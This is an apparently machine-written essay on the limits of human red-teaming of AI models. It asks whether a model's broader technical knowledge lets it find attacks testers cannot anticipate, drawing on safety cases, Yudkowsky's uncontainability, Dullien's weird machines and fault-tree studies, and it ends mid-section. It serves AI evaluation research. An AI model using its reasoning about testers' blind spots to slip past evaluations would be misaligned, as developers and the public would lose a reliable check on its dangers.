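# Superhuman technical knowledge and the attacks human red teams would not anticipate

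## The worry and the terms needed to state it

A red team is a group of people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find out how someone hostile could break it. The practice came out of military war games, spread to computer security, and is now a routine part of how AI developers test their models before release. The *red team* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines the team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry adds that the exercise typically runs for a significant period, in a realistic setting, under set rules.

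When a red team gets in, it proves that the system has a weakness, which the owner can then fix. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. Most owners treat it as an upper bound on the risk, reasoning that if skilled people with time and good tools couldn't get in, a real attacker probably can't do much better.

The worry is that an AI model could make this reading unsafe. A model might have more technical knowledge than any human team about obscure flaws, software internals, infrastructure layouts and the ways hardware leaks information. If so, it could find attacks that the team would never have tried, and the team's failure to find an attack would not show that the model, or a person using it, would also fail.

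### From "nobody got in" to "nobody could"

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains in unusual detail how a developer can turn a red team's results into a bound. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm, and the safeguards meant to stop it: refusal training, input and output filters, and account bans. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red team members try to get the assistant to fulfil them. For each member, the developer plots hours spent against requests fulfilled. The developer then pools and extrapolates these curves and combines them with estimates of how many people would attempt the harm and how long they would keep trying. The result is an expected level of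 harm, which the developer compares with a threshold.

The argument depends on the red team being at least as good as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues state this as a separate claim, that red-team members are on average more competent than the individual attackers and have competitive resources and strong incentives. The attackers they consider are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The claim is quite believable for such attackers, but much less so for a novice who can question a second, unrestricted model with more technical knowledge than the red team.

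Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of misuse work only if testers can identify every threat vector that malicious actors could exploit. They think testers could meet this standard in principle but that current practice falls short. On their account, a test can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Their best evidence is a case in which only the testers' method changed. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type in a benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better agent scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks), and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

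An attack vector is a route by which an attacker can make a system do what its owner wants to prevent. A red team's search space is the set of attacks it could come up with and try, given its knowledge, tools and time. The upper-bound reading assumes that this space covers what the real attacker would try. The quantity in dispute is the knowledge gap, *w*, which is the share of a model's workable attacks that falls outside the team's search space. If a model could carry out forty attacks on some system and the team could have come up with thirty of them, *w* is 0.25.

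Statistics alone cannot show that red-team tests represent real attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test in which a model gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful prompts. This result puts the rate of harmful answers below about 0.57%, with 95% confidence, but only for prompts drawn the way the testers drew theirs. If all the harm lies in a region that the tests almost never reach and real use almost always does, the test would still be expected to find nothing, and the real rate could be close to 100%. The paper is a single-author preprint from a security firm's laboratory, but this argument is elementary and does not depend on contested data. An argument from outside the test is therefore needed to connect what the testers tried with what attackers will try. An attacker who knows more than the testers directly threatens that argument, because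 such an attacker targets the region the testers left alone.

People made the same mistake with locks two centuries ago. The London locksmith Joseph Bramah displayed a lock in his shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021), no one succeeded for 61 years. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) makes that record less impressive, reporting that only one person had tried before 1851, an unidentified mechanic who gave up after a week in 1817. Then Hobbs, an American locksmith with purpose-made instruments, opened the lock in 51 hours spread over 16 days. The contest was a poor guide to how the lock would fare against burglars. Hobbs had free access to the lock and could leave an instrument in the keyhole throughout, which no burglar could hope for. But the rules excluded force, and one journalist of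 the 1850s remarked that housebreakers got through the best locks with a crowbar.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made much the same complaint about prizes for breaking codes. In *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) asked whether ten people who each spend a hundred hours on a contest have done a thousand hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things. His example was FEAL, an encryption algorithm from the 1980s. Nobody ever won the prize its designers had offered, but cryptographers went on to break the algorithm repeatedly by other means. Schneier preferred to trust systems that experts had analysed for years, which is surely a better measure than a contest. But years of analysis are still a measure of effort, and effort indicates knowledge only when the analysts keep learning new things.

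Developers know about the problem and try to compensate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or safeguards set looser than in real use, because a bad actor might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to avoid shared blind spots. These measures compensate for limited time and ignorance of the safeguards, but they don't supply technical knowledge that both groups lack, such as knowledge of an undocumented processor quirk. Nor do they correct what intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, which a list of definitions from the University at Albany (2019) describes as the biased assumption that an adversary shares the analyst's own worldview, goals and way of deciding. Some public accounts of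 red teaming acknowledge its limits. The GPT-4 case study in *AI Red Teaming* (2023), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says the exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

### Terms from computer security

Five terms recur in the evidence. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker can abuse | A shop's website shows a customer's invoice to anyone who changes the number in the page's address |
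| Exploit | A working method of abusing a vulnerability | A short program that runs through the invoice numbers and saves every page |
| Zero-day | A vulnerability unknown to the software's developers | The invoice flaw, until the day someone tells the website's programmers |
| Side channel | Information that leaks through a system's physical behaviour, such as timing or power use, and not through its intended outputs | A password check that takes slightly longer when the first letters are right |
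| Fuzzer | A program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes | A tool that opens millions of damaged image files in a photo viewer and keeps the ones that crash it |

TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* distinguishes the flaw from the method of exploiting it, which everyday usage often confuses. It defines a zero-day attack as the use of that method before the developers have had any time to respond. NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers unknown flaws in hardware and firmware as well as software. IT Brew's *Zero-day attacks* includes well-known cases such as Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit.

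A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the developers, though the red team may know about it. The simplest form of the worry is that a model could find a flaw that neither group knows about. But an attack can also fall outside the red team's search space without using a zero-day, if it combines published facts that no one on the team has connected. The search space includes more than the team's members have imagined, because tools such as fuzzers can find flaws that no one had thought of. It is still limited, since a fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss a flaw that leaks data without causing a crash.

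### Three ways to miss an attack

Suppose a small museum locks its one valuable painting in a strongroom each night. It hires three experienced locksmiths to spend a week trying to reach the painting, and they fail. A month later a thief takes it. What the museum should have done differently depends on how the thief got in.

In one version, the building has sixty windows. The locksmiths had tested forty-five when the week ran out, and the thief came in through one of the other fifteen, which had a broken latch. The locksmiths missed this attack for lack of effort. They knew how to test a latch and had time to test any one window, but not all sixty. Another week, a fourth locksmith, or a better plan for dividing up the building would probably have been enough.

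In another version, the museum shared a fire-alarm panel with the café next door, and an alarm on that panel released every door in the building, including the strongroom's. The thief set off the alarm in the café and walked in. The locksmiths missed this attack because they lacked the necessary knowledge. The caretaker knew about the shared panel and the electrician knew about the doors, but neither was on the team. The locksmiths could have tested the doors for a year without finding the attack, though they would have understood it at once if someone had described it. The museum needed to put different people on the team, or at least give the team the wiring diagrams.

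Now suppose that six months before the burglary, the thief donates an orchid display with a powerful humidifier to the gallery that backs onto the strongroom. The wall between the two rooms is gypsum block, which loses much of its strength when damp, and by spring he can push through it with a garden spade. If the locksmiths had read this plan in advance, they would have dismissed it, because they would have seen no use for a humidifier in a burglary. The attack was unrecognisable to them, meaning that even with the plan in front of them, they would not have expected it to work until someone taught them that damp weakens gypsum.

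Adding an expert is a poor remedy here, since the locksmiths had no reason to send for a plasterer. Asking an outsider for ideas may also fail if the locksmiths judge them. Two remedies remain. The museum can test odd plans on a mock-up of the building instead of judging them by eye, which takes money and a willingness to look foolish. Or it can protect the painting in a way that doesn't require listing the routes a thief might take, such as an alarm on the frame that sounds however the thief got in. Schneier drew a similar lesson from physical attacks on smart cards on his blog, Schneier on Security. He doubted that more effort could make the cards resistant, and recommended designs in which the card holds no secret that its holder would want.

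All three labels describe an attack in relation to a particular team. A plasterer on the museum's team would have found the orchids suspicious. This is why breadth of knowledge matters so much to the argument about AI. Barnett and Thiergart point out that even models trained on internet text take in far more varied material than any person, and they suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that people miss. This is a conjecture about how a gap could arise and doesn't estimate its size. In the extreme case, which theorists call strong uncontainability, a better-informed agent's best plans are ones its testers could not recognise in advance.

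The difference between effort and knowledge also shows up in the arithmetic. Let *f* be the share of the attacks inside its search space that a team actually finds. Of all the attacks open to the model, the share missing from the team's report is then

*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*).

With *w* at 0.2 and *f* at 0.5, the team misses 60% of the attacks. Unlimited effort with the same knowledge would raise *f* to 1, but the team would still miss 20%.

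Kaur's formula for the weight of a clean result leads to the same place. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one red-team campaign finds a way in if a way in exists, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports one when there is none. After *n* independent campaigns that find nothing, the odds that a way in exists change by a factor of

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

Take *q*₀ as zero. If lack of effort is the only obstacle and each campaign has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten clean campaigns cut the odds to about 35% of what they were, and thirty cut them to about 4%. If the attack depends on a fact that nobody has, *q*₁ is zero as well, the factor is 1, and the thirtieth campaign has taught the owner as little as the first. Kaur recommends measuring *q*₁ by running the procedure on a reference case known to have the problem. That is good practice, but it can only measure how well a team finds the sort of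 problem that someone already knows how to plant. (Statisticians can also estimate how many attacks remain from how often testers rediscover each other's findings, with a similar blind spot.)

Exotic attacks seem to matter little for most software, because real attackers take the easy way. Schneier on Security's *Essays* (1998) include a comparison with a front-door lock, where going from four pins to ten raises the number of possible keys from 10,000 to 10 billion but probably makes the house no safer, since burglars smash windows. But a competent red team finds the easy attacks and the owner blocks them, so the attacks that remain are weighted towards those the team could not think of. The knowledge gap should therefore matter most for the systems that people have tested hardest, which tend to be the ones whose failure would do the most damage.

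Researchers who propose testing AI models as potential adversaries concede that the tests may fail if a model is far better than people at hacking. How much this matters is an empirical question. It depends on what share of a model's possible attacks a human red team would not think to try, and on how fast that share is growing.

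## The theoretical argument that a better-informed attacker has options its testers cannot list

The main theoretical case for a knowledge gap comes from Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about risks from advanced AI, wrote the central article in 2015. He was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, so only part of his argument applies to a language model that just knows a lot about processors.

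### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

The argument starts from the idea of a rich domain. A domain is any setting in which an agent pursues a goal, such as a chess board, a company's network or the physical world. It is rich, relative to a given intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

1. The search space is too large and irregular for that intelligence to cover all the best strategies.
2. The known rules of the domain do not make it easy to prove that a particular outcome is impossible.

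Tic-tac-toe on paper fails the first condition because anyone can learn to play it perfectly, and even a perfect machine can then only draw against them. Chess on an abstract board meets the first condition because nobody can survey all the good strategies, but its rules still exclude many outcomes, however skilled the player. For example, a bishop that starts on a white square can never capture a piece on a black one.

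A chess player in a real room has options beyond the legal moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of them, including bribing the referees, drugging the opponent and swapping pieces when the opponent looks away. The article claims that almost every practical problem is rich, or might be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world affect many other things. It says people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that any superintelligence has strategies they cannot foresee, unless its options are as narrow as reporting which statements follow from the axioms of set theory. The article, which is marked as unfinished, doesn't derive this number. However, a physical connection gives an attacker an option only if the attacker can control its effect. In the article's counterexample, a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the moon, but nobody could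 steer the moon that way.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when observers can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or sharply predict what it can and can't do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can be quite sure that it won't physically tip the board over.

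Yudkowsky describes several ways an agent can surprise its observers. It may be cleverer than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. An agent that is less capable than people overall may still surprise them because it searches a part of the space of options that people handle badly. An agent may also know facts that its observers don't. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can use such facts to form strategies that its observers wouldn't recognise in advance as successful.

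His illustration is an air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might think of running cold river water over nearby surfaces, and would certainly understand that solution, because everyone knows that cold water cools what it touches. A sketch of an air conditioner would show the same person a closed loop of pipe, partly indoors and partly outdoors, and a pump that circulates the same fluid through it, with no obvious source of cold. To see why the house cools, the viewer has to know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands, so the fluid can shed heat outdoors at high pressure and absorb heat indoors at low pressure. The viewer also has to know that electricity can drive the pump. Without these facts, the viewer would see no reason for the device to cool the house, and studying the sketch for longer wouldn't help much.

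The example depends on the words "in advance". Anyone standing next to a running air conditioner would accept that it works. The museum's locksmiths could likewise have learned from a mock-up what they would have dismissed on paper.

### Unknown territory and firm limits

Whether such strategies exist depends on how much of the domain people still don't understand. The usual example of a poorly understood domain is human psychology, which is complicated and has a long record of newly discovered tricks that surprised people. History supports the point more generally, since people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, despite having the same kind of brain. It would be odd if the present generation were the first with nothing important left to learn.

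Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, adds an argument from biology. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given people roughly the least intelligence their ancestors could survive on, and there is no reason to think that this minimum is enough to understand all of physical reality. Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. As far as anyone can tell, no other species has ever had that understanding. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a success after *n* failures in a row at 1/(*n* + 2), which is tiny when *n* runs into the billions, so humans probably lack it too. Wolpert admits that this argument is crude. Humans are the only species that does physics, so it is hard to treat them as a random draw from all species.

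Wolpert's arguments seem to matter little for red teams. They concern ideas that no human could have, and a machine that people designed seems unlikely to be vulnerable mainly to attacks that depend on such ideas. A language model also learns most of its facts from text that people wrote, so someone already knew most of them.

By contrast, people can rule out some options in domains they understand well. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely, and the physics behind them, so they can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The apparent absence of aliens is weaker evidence of a similar limit. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, some older civilisation would probably have used it to get here.

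These are good arguments about outcomes, but they are less useful for predicting methods. The chemist can be confident that a thief won't turn lead into gold, but that doesn't help a bank work out how a thief might reach the gold already in its vault, since none of the possible routes would break a law of nature. Most security questions are like the bank's. A physical limit helps a defender only when it rules out the harm itself, whatever method the attacker uses.

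### Which side computers fall on

No single person knows all of any large computer system, and the parts interact in ways that nobody planned. This is true even though people designed every instruction a processor carries out and either wrote every line of the software or, increasingly, asked a model to write it.

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* explains how this happens. It treats a program as an attempt to imitate a simpler machine that the programmer has in mind. The intended machine has a limited set of states, such as "waiting for a password", and rules for moving between them. The real computer has far more states. Even the toy computer in the paper has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, which allows 2^2,097,152 different memory contents, a number about 631,000 digits long.

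Almost none of these contents correspond to a state the programmer intended. Dullien calls the unintended states weird, except for those the program passes through harmlessly between one intended state and the next. If a bug or a hardware fault puts the program into a weird state, it keeps applying its usual rules to contents that make no sense. Whoever controls the input is then in effect programming a new computer that nobody designed. Dullien argues that the number of states this accidental computer has is very difficult to work out, and that nobody can tell beforehand how powerful it is. Often there is no complete description of the intended machine to compare it with.

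Experts quite regularly misjudge whether attackers can exploit a flaw. Dullien gives three examples: flaws in the mail program Sendmail, flaws in the web server Apache, and random bit flips caused by failing hardware. In each case, a large part of the security and computer science community was convinced that attackers couldn't make meaningful use of the problem, but attackers or researchers later did. These cases come close to real examples of unrecognisable attacks, because the experts knew about the flaws and still didn't expect attacks through them to work. But Dullien doesn't count the cases in which the sceptics were right, so his examples can't show how often such mistakes happen.

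The same paper contains a result that points the other way. Dullien wrote two versions of a small program that stores up to 5,000 secrets and releases each one to anyone who supplies the right password. One version keeps the entries in a chain of linked records and the other in a plain list. He imagined an attacker who can pause the program at any moment and flip any single bit of memory outside a few protected cells. This attacker can steal a secret from the linked version but gains almost nothing from the flip against the plain list. Dullien's proof sorts all possible flips into five kinds of change and shows that an attacker who couldn't flip bits would do just as well with at most 10,000 extra messages. Since the passwords are 32-bit numbers, that many extra guesses raise the chance of success by only about 1 in 430,000.

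The plain-list version runs on the same computer, with the same enormous number of possible memory contents, but it is safe because its states are regular enough for a person to reason about them in groups. So size alone doesn't make a domain rich. Dullien assumes that the attacker flips only one bit and that the program is secure without the flip. If those assumptions hold, an attacker who knew far more than Dullien would gain nothing here. The model also leaves out the real machine's power use and timing, so the proof doesn't cover side-channel attacks.

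That omission matters most for hardware, where the designer's description simplifies a physical object. Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips, lets software flip bits it should not be able to change. Evolutionary search has also produced circuits that rely on physical effects their designers never planned. Still, as with the pebble and the moon, many real physical effects in a chip are of no use to anyone.

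Large networks are probably the least well understood. They combine programs and devices from many makers, in arrangements that change constantly, and they include employees who can be tricked. We can therefore learn little about a network from a proof about one program in it.

*The zero-days are numbered*, a post by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, is more optimistic about software and concludes that "the defects are finite". It reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and that Mozilla had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla disagrees with commentators who expect future models to discover kinds of flaw that people can't comprehend. It argues that people built Firefox in modules so that other people could reason about it.

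Finiteness doesn't establish much, since the number of possible chess games is finite too. Modularity is a better reason, and it fits Dullien's result about the plain list. But Mozilla is judging flaws after seeing them, when most things look findable, and its standard is the best researcher in the world, not the particular people on a red team. Attackers also work across modules, and Mozilla describes how they combine a flaw in the code that displays web pages with another in the sandbox meant to confine that code. It also warns in a footnote that software may outgrow human comprehension as AI systems write more of it.

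In *What about the price?*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, fraetor (2026) quotes another reader's fear that defenders will have to trust tools that find things people can't understand. Computers at least make it easy to test things. A team can confirm that an exploit works by running it on a spare machine, even if they don't understand it, but only if someone has given them the exploit.

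On this evidence, most software is closer to chess than to eleventh-century physics. People know the basic rules, and the gaps in their knowledge are mainly about what follows from those rules. Hardware leaves more room for facts that hardly anyone knows. But the argument for a knowledge gap requires only an attacker who knows more than the red team, not unknown laws of nature or even a very intelligent machine.

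### The argument from breadth

An example with invented numbers shows why breadth of knowledge might matter so much. Ten specialists know 100 facts each, with no overlap, and an attack works by combining two facts. A set of *n* facts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so each specialist knows 4,950 pairs and the ten separately know a total of 49,500. A model that knows all 1,000 facts knows 499,500 pairs. In about 90% of these pairs, the two facts are known by different specialists, so no single specialist could notice the combination. If an attack needs three facts, about 99% of the combinations require knowledge from at least two specialists.

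In a team of ten equally knowledgeable specialists, a single person knows both facts in about one in ten pairs, almost regardless of how many facts each specialist knows. Larger teams know more in total, but this share is smaller because their knowledge is divided among more people.

In one real case, useful knowledge lay split in this way for years. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, looked for pairs of scientific literatures that never cite each other but together imply something that neither implies alone. Swanson had found such a pair in the 1980s in the articles on dietary fish oil and those on Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which blood vessels in the fingers overreact to cold. Read together, they implied that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had proposed before. His 1989 letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive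 Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited a controlled trial in 32 patients as confirmation. The trial was small and the subject was medicine, but every fact behind the hypothesis was already in print, and the link was missed because nobody had read either literature with the other in mind.

The 90% figure still overstates the gap, because most pairs of facts are useless and the useful ones tend to fall within one field. Two facts about the same memory chip are much more likely to make an attack than one fact about the chip and one about payroll software. Suppose that a pair inside one specialist's field is twenty times as likely to be useful as a pair that spans two fields. The share of useful pairs that span two people then drops from 90% to about 31%. If the ratio is a hundred to one, the share drops to about 8%.

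Team members also share what they know. Suppose each specialist tells all the others ten of their 100 facts. For a pair of facts split between two specialists, someone now knows both if at least one of the two was shared, which is true of 19% of such pairs. With the ratio of twenty to one, the share of useful pairs that no single member knows falls from 31% to about 25%. If everyone shares half of their facts, it falls to about 8%. Real teams should do better than these figures suggest, because people pass on what they think is relevant. They can also do worse, because a specialist may not realise that a colleague needs a dull fact from the specialist's own field.

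Testers can also look things up, and much technical knowledge is public. For many attacks, this probably removes most of the attacker's advantage. But a search engine needs a query, so it mainly helps testers who already suspect a connection. Before Swanson, a doctor could have looked up fish oil in minutes but had no particular reason to.

The model has difficulties too, because it can know two facts without having connected them. A realistic 100,000 facts form about 5 billion pairs, and at a minute per pair, a thousand copies of a model would need more than nine years to go through them. *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay on why language models seem to have few original insights, proposes a program that draws random pairs of concepts from memory, asks a model to look for a connection and has a critic discard the dull results. The essay notes that models don't normally do anything like this, since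 they work only on the task they receive. It roughly estimates the extra cost at up to twenty times that of ordinary use, because almost no pair produces anything useful. It also suggests that the most distant connections may be the valuable ones, in which case there is no easy way to narrow the search.

A model with broad knowledge therefore has an advantage only if it can guess which combinations are worth trying, or if someone pays for a lot of wasted search. The pairs illustration makes it plausible that the knowledge gap is above zero. But a few reasonable changes to its assumptions change the result from 90% to 8%, so a red team can't use it to judge whether its own gap is large enough to worry about.

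### More facts or better reasoning

When a model finds an attack that a team missed, it may have known something the team didn't, or it may have reasoned better from the same facts. Documents and outside experts help a team that lacks facts, but they would do little for a team that reasons less well than the model. Four tests would help distinguish between these explanations.

| Test | If the team lacked facts | If the model reasoned better |
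|---|---|---|
| Give the team more time but no new information | Little changes | The team may get there slowly |
| Give the team the missing facts and let it try again | The team finds the attack | The team still fails |
| Show the team the finished plan and ask whether it would work | The team may doubt it until someone teaches it the facts | The team can check each step and agree |
| Have both attack an invented system after reading the same complete manual | Most of the model's advantage disappears | The advantage remains |

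The test with the invented system resembles chess, where a novice who knows all the rules still loses to a program. It is the cleanest of the four tests, though a model might benefit from having read about thousands of similar systems.

In practice the two causes overlap, because a good enough reasoner can work out a missing fact or discover it by experiment. *That Alien Message* (Rational Animations, 2024), a film of a 2008 short story by Yudkowsky, takes this to an extreme. Humanity receives a slow trickle of data from an alien civilisation, and the story uses this to suggest how much a superior intelligence could achieve with very little information. This thought experiment is not evidence about any actual system, but it illustrates how an attacker who starts with fewer facts may acquire more.

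In the second test, giving a team only the one fact it lacked reveals much of the answer, because the team can infer that the fact must matter. If the museum's locksmiths received a single sheet about the fire-alarm panel, they would go straight to the panel. A fairer test would put that sheet in a folder with a hundred others about the building, most of them irrelevant, and see whether anyone recognizes its importance.

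## How much human testers miss: experiments and statistical estimates

A team can gauge its knowledge gap with little effort by asking its members how much they have probably missed. Psychologists have studied how well people answer this kind of question, mostly outside computer security, and found that the answers tend to be much too low.

### Judging what a list leaves out

The best-known experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), tested whether people would notice that important causes were missing from a diagram of why a car won't start. Engineers draw these diagrams, called fault trees, to organise the ways a system can fail. The main causes form the branches, and more specific causes hang below them. Risk analysts use fault trees for hazards such as nuclear power and buried waste, and critics worried that the trees would leave out important routes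 to disaster.

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". One group of college students saw this tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start, and divide those trips among the branches on the page. The experimenters told them that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

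Students who noticed that causes had been deleted should have counted them under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those for a group of professional mechanics who repeated the task.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches deleted | Share given to "other" | Share due to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
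| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds up what people who saw the full tree (93 students and 13 mechanics) gave to the deleted branches and to "other". The students with pruned trees gave the unlisted causes roughly a third of that total and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The students whose tree had no battery branch gave 22.7% to all unlisted causes combined, less than the 26.4% that the full-tree group gave to batteries alone.

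The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people, but their data suggest a somewhat larger difference. The mechanics moved about 41% of the deleted branches' weight into "other", compared with about 16% for students with the same tree. The groups of mechanics were very small, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Expertise seems to have helped, but the mechanics still accounted for less than half of what was missing.

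A second study repeated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. An owner who reads a red team's short list of attack routes may likewise conclude that the system is safer than it is, even if the report warns that the list is incomplete. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they split it into two branches, so a report's layout may influence its readers.

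Nobody in these studies measured how often cars really fail to start. The share "due" came from the opinions of other people who saw a longer list, so the experiment shows that judgments depend on the list but doesn't show how wrong they are. The participants also didn't have to search for missing causes. They knew about the deleted ones, and many would surely have mentioned a flat battery if asked to name a cause. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how badly people allow for attacks they haven't thought of than of how many attacks a team would miss. People seem unlikely to do better with causes they have never heard of.

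Psychologists disagree about the explanation. Slovic and colleagues attribute the effect to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes instead that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little, so their estimates depend mainly on the number of categories. The effect shrank as people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Equal shares can't fully explain the car results. With four categories, "other" would start at 25%, and for the students without a battery branch, any adjustment towards the 61% implied by the full tree should have raised it. Their estimate was slightly below 25%, and the students with the other pruned tree gave only 14%. People may assume that a category marked "other"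 is small.

The car experiment itself seems to have no preregistered replication. The closest is a test of the related claim that estimates shift with how a question divides up the possibilities. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several studies from 2003 with 603 American participants. They call the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker than in the original. This supports the general idea, but the estimate of the effect's size in the car study comes from groups of 13 to 93 people in the 1970s.

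Experts also tend to be too sure of their estimates. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. As Slovic and colleagues report, each engineer also gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers thought, and their errors independent, this would happen about once in 128 tries. (The errors were probably not independent, since the engineers had learned the same soil mechanics. Members of a red team who trained together have the same problem.)

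The same chapter lists accidents that experts failed to foresee, and several look like missed combinations. The reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, and one fire damaged all of them because their electrical cables ran close together. Someone who knew both the cooling systems and the cable routes could have predicted this, just as someone who knew the museum's alarm panel and its doors could have predicted the burglary. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. The list is a selection of failures, so it can't show how often experts overlook such things.

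Kates (1962), whom Slovic and colleagues quote, studied people who live on flood plains and found that they seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from the floods they remembered. An owner who assumes that no attack could be worse than the red team's best one makes much the same mistake.

### What reviewers and hackers find

Studies of code review come closer to the work of a red team. In a code review, programmers read each other's changes before they are added to the product. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, asked developers to find vulnerable code planted in Anchor CMS, a program for managing websites. When experimenters plant the flaws, they know the total and can calculate what share the reviewers missed. In this study and later ones on real projects, developers could spot certain kinds of flaw,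 such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in another visitor's browser. But they caught a fairly low share of security problems overall.

The participants were mostly developers, not professional attackers, so a good red team should do better. But planted flaws have the same limit as Kaur's reference cases, so the miss rate corresponds to 1 − *f* in the earlier formula and can't be used to estimate *w*.

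Records from real projects have the reverse problem, because nobody knows the total number of vulnerabilities. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one request in 650. The true rate may be higher, because the study was about what code review can discover. A flaw that every reviewer overlooked leaves no trace in the review, so a project with careless reviewers would appear to have very few vulnerable changes.

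Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) partly got around this by using flaws that were discovered later. They studied Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where every change must pass a review, and compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that let one through. This is a case-control study, like those doctors use to compare patients with healthy people. It can show how the two kinds of review differ, but it can't give the overall miss rate, because the researchers choose how many of each kind to include. It also leaves out defects that no one has noticed yet.

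Some experiments roughly separate effort from knowledge by having developers review the same code twice, with a warning about a particular type of flaw before the second review. A significant number of developers who had missed a popular type of vulnerability found it after the warning, so they evidently knew enough to recognise it but hadn't been looking for it. The warning also helped developers find flaws in how a program checks its input, but many still missed them if the code didn't suggest a familiar attack. Those developers probably lacked the necessary knowledge. This is a small version of the test in which a team gets the missing fact and tries again, and it has the same weakness, which is that nobody will be there to warn a real red team.

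Votipka and colleagues (2018) compared how software testers look for flaws before a product's release with how hackers look for them afterwards. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* recounts that the researchers derived a single discovery process common to both groups. If testers and hackers search in the same way and still find different things, the difference must come from something else, such as their time, motivation, access or knowledge. Teaching testers a better procedure may then do little to widen their search.

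*The Industrial Age of Hacking* adds a step to Votipka's process in which the team deliberately chooses which software to work on. It notes that finding vulnerabilities on a large scale still seemed out of reach in 2020, partly because setting up the automated tools took people so much work. A team with limited hours therefore never examines many targets and misses the flaws in them, however much it knows. Hiring more people can help only to a point, because companies depend on a limited number of qualified experts to examine code by hand (Votipka, 2020, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*). If many companies draw on the same small pool, an attack outside one team's search space is more likely to be outside the next team's as well.

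Companies try to reach more testers through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. The bounties attract people with more varied backgrounds than any one team has. Some of their reports describe the same flaw, and a statistician can use these repeats to estimate how many flaws remain to be found.

### What repeated finds reveal

The methods come from problems such as estimating how many butterfly species live in a forest when a collector has caught only some of them. Species the collector caught only once, and so nearly missed, are better evidence of how many remain uncaught than species caught many times.

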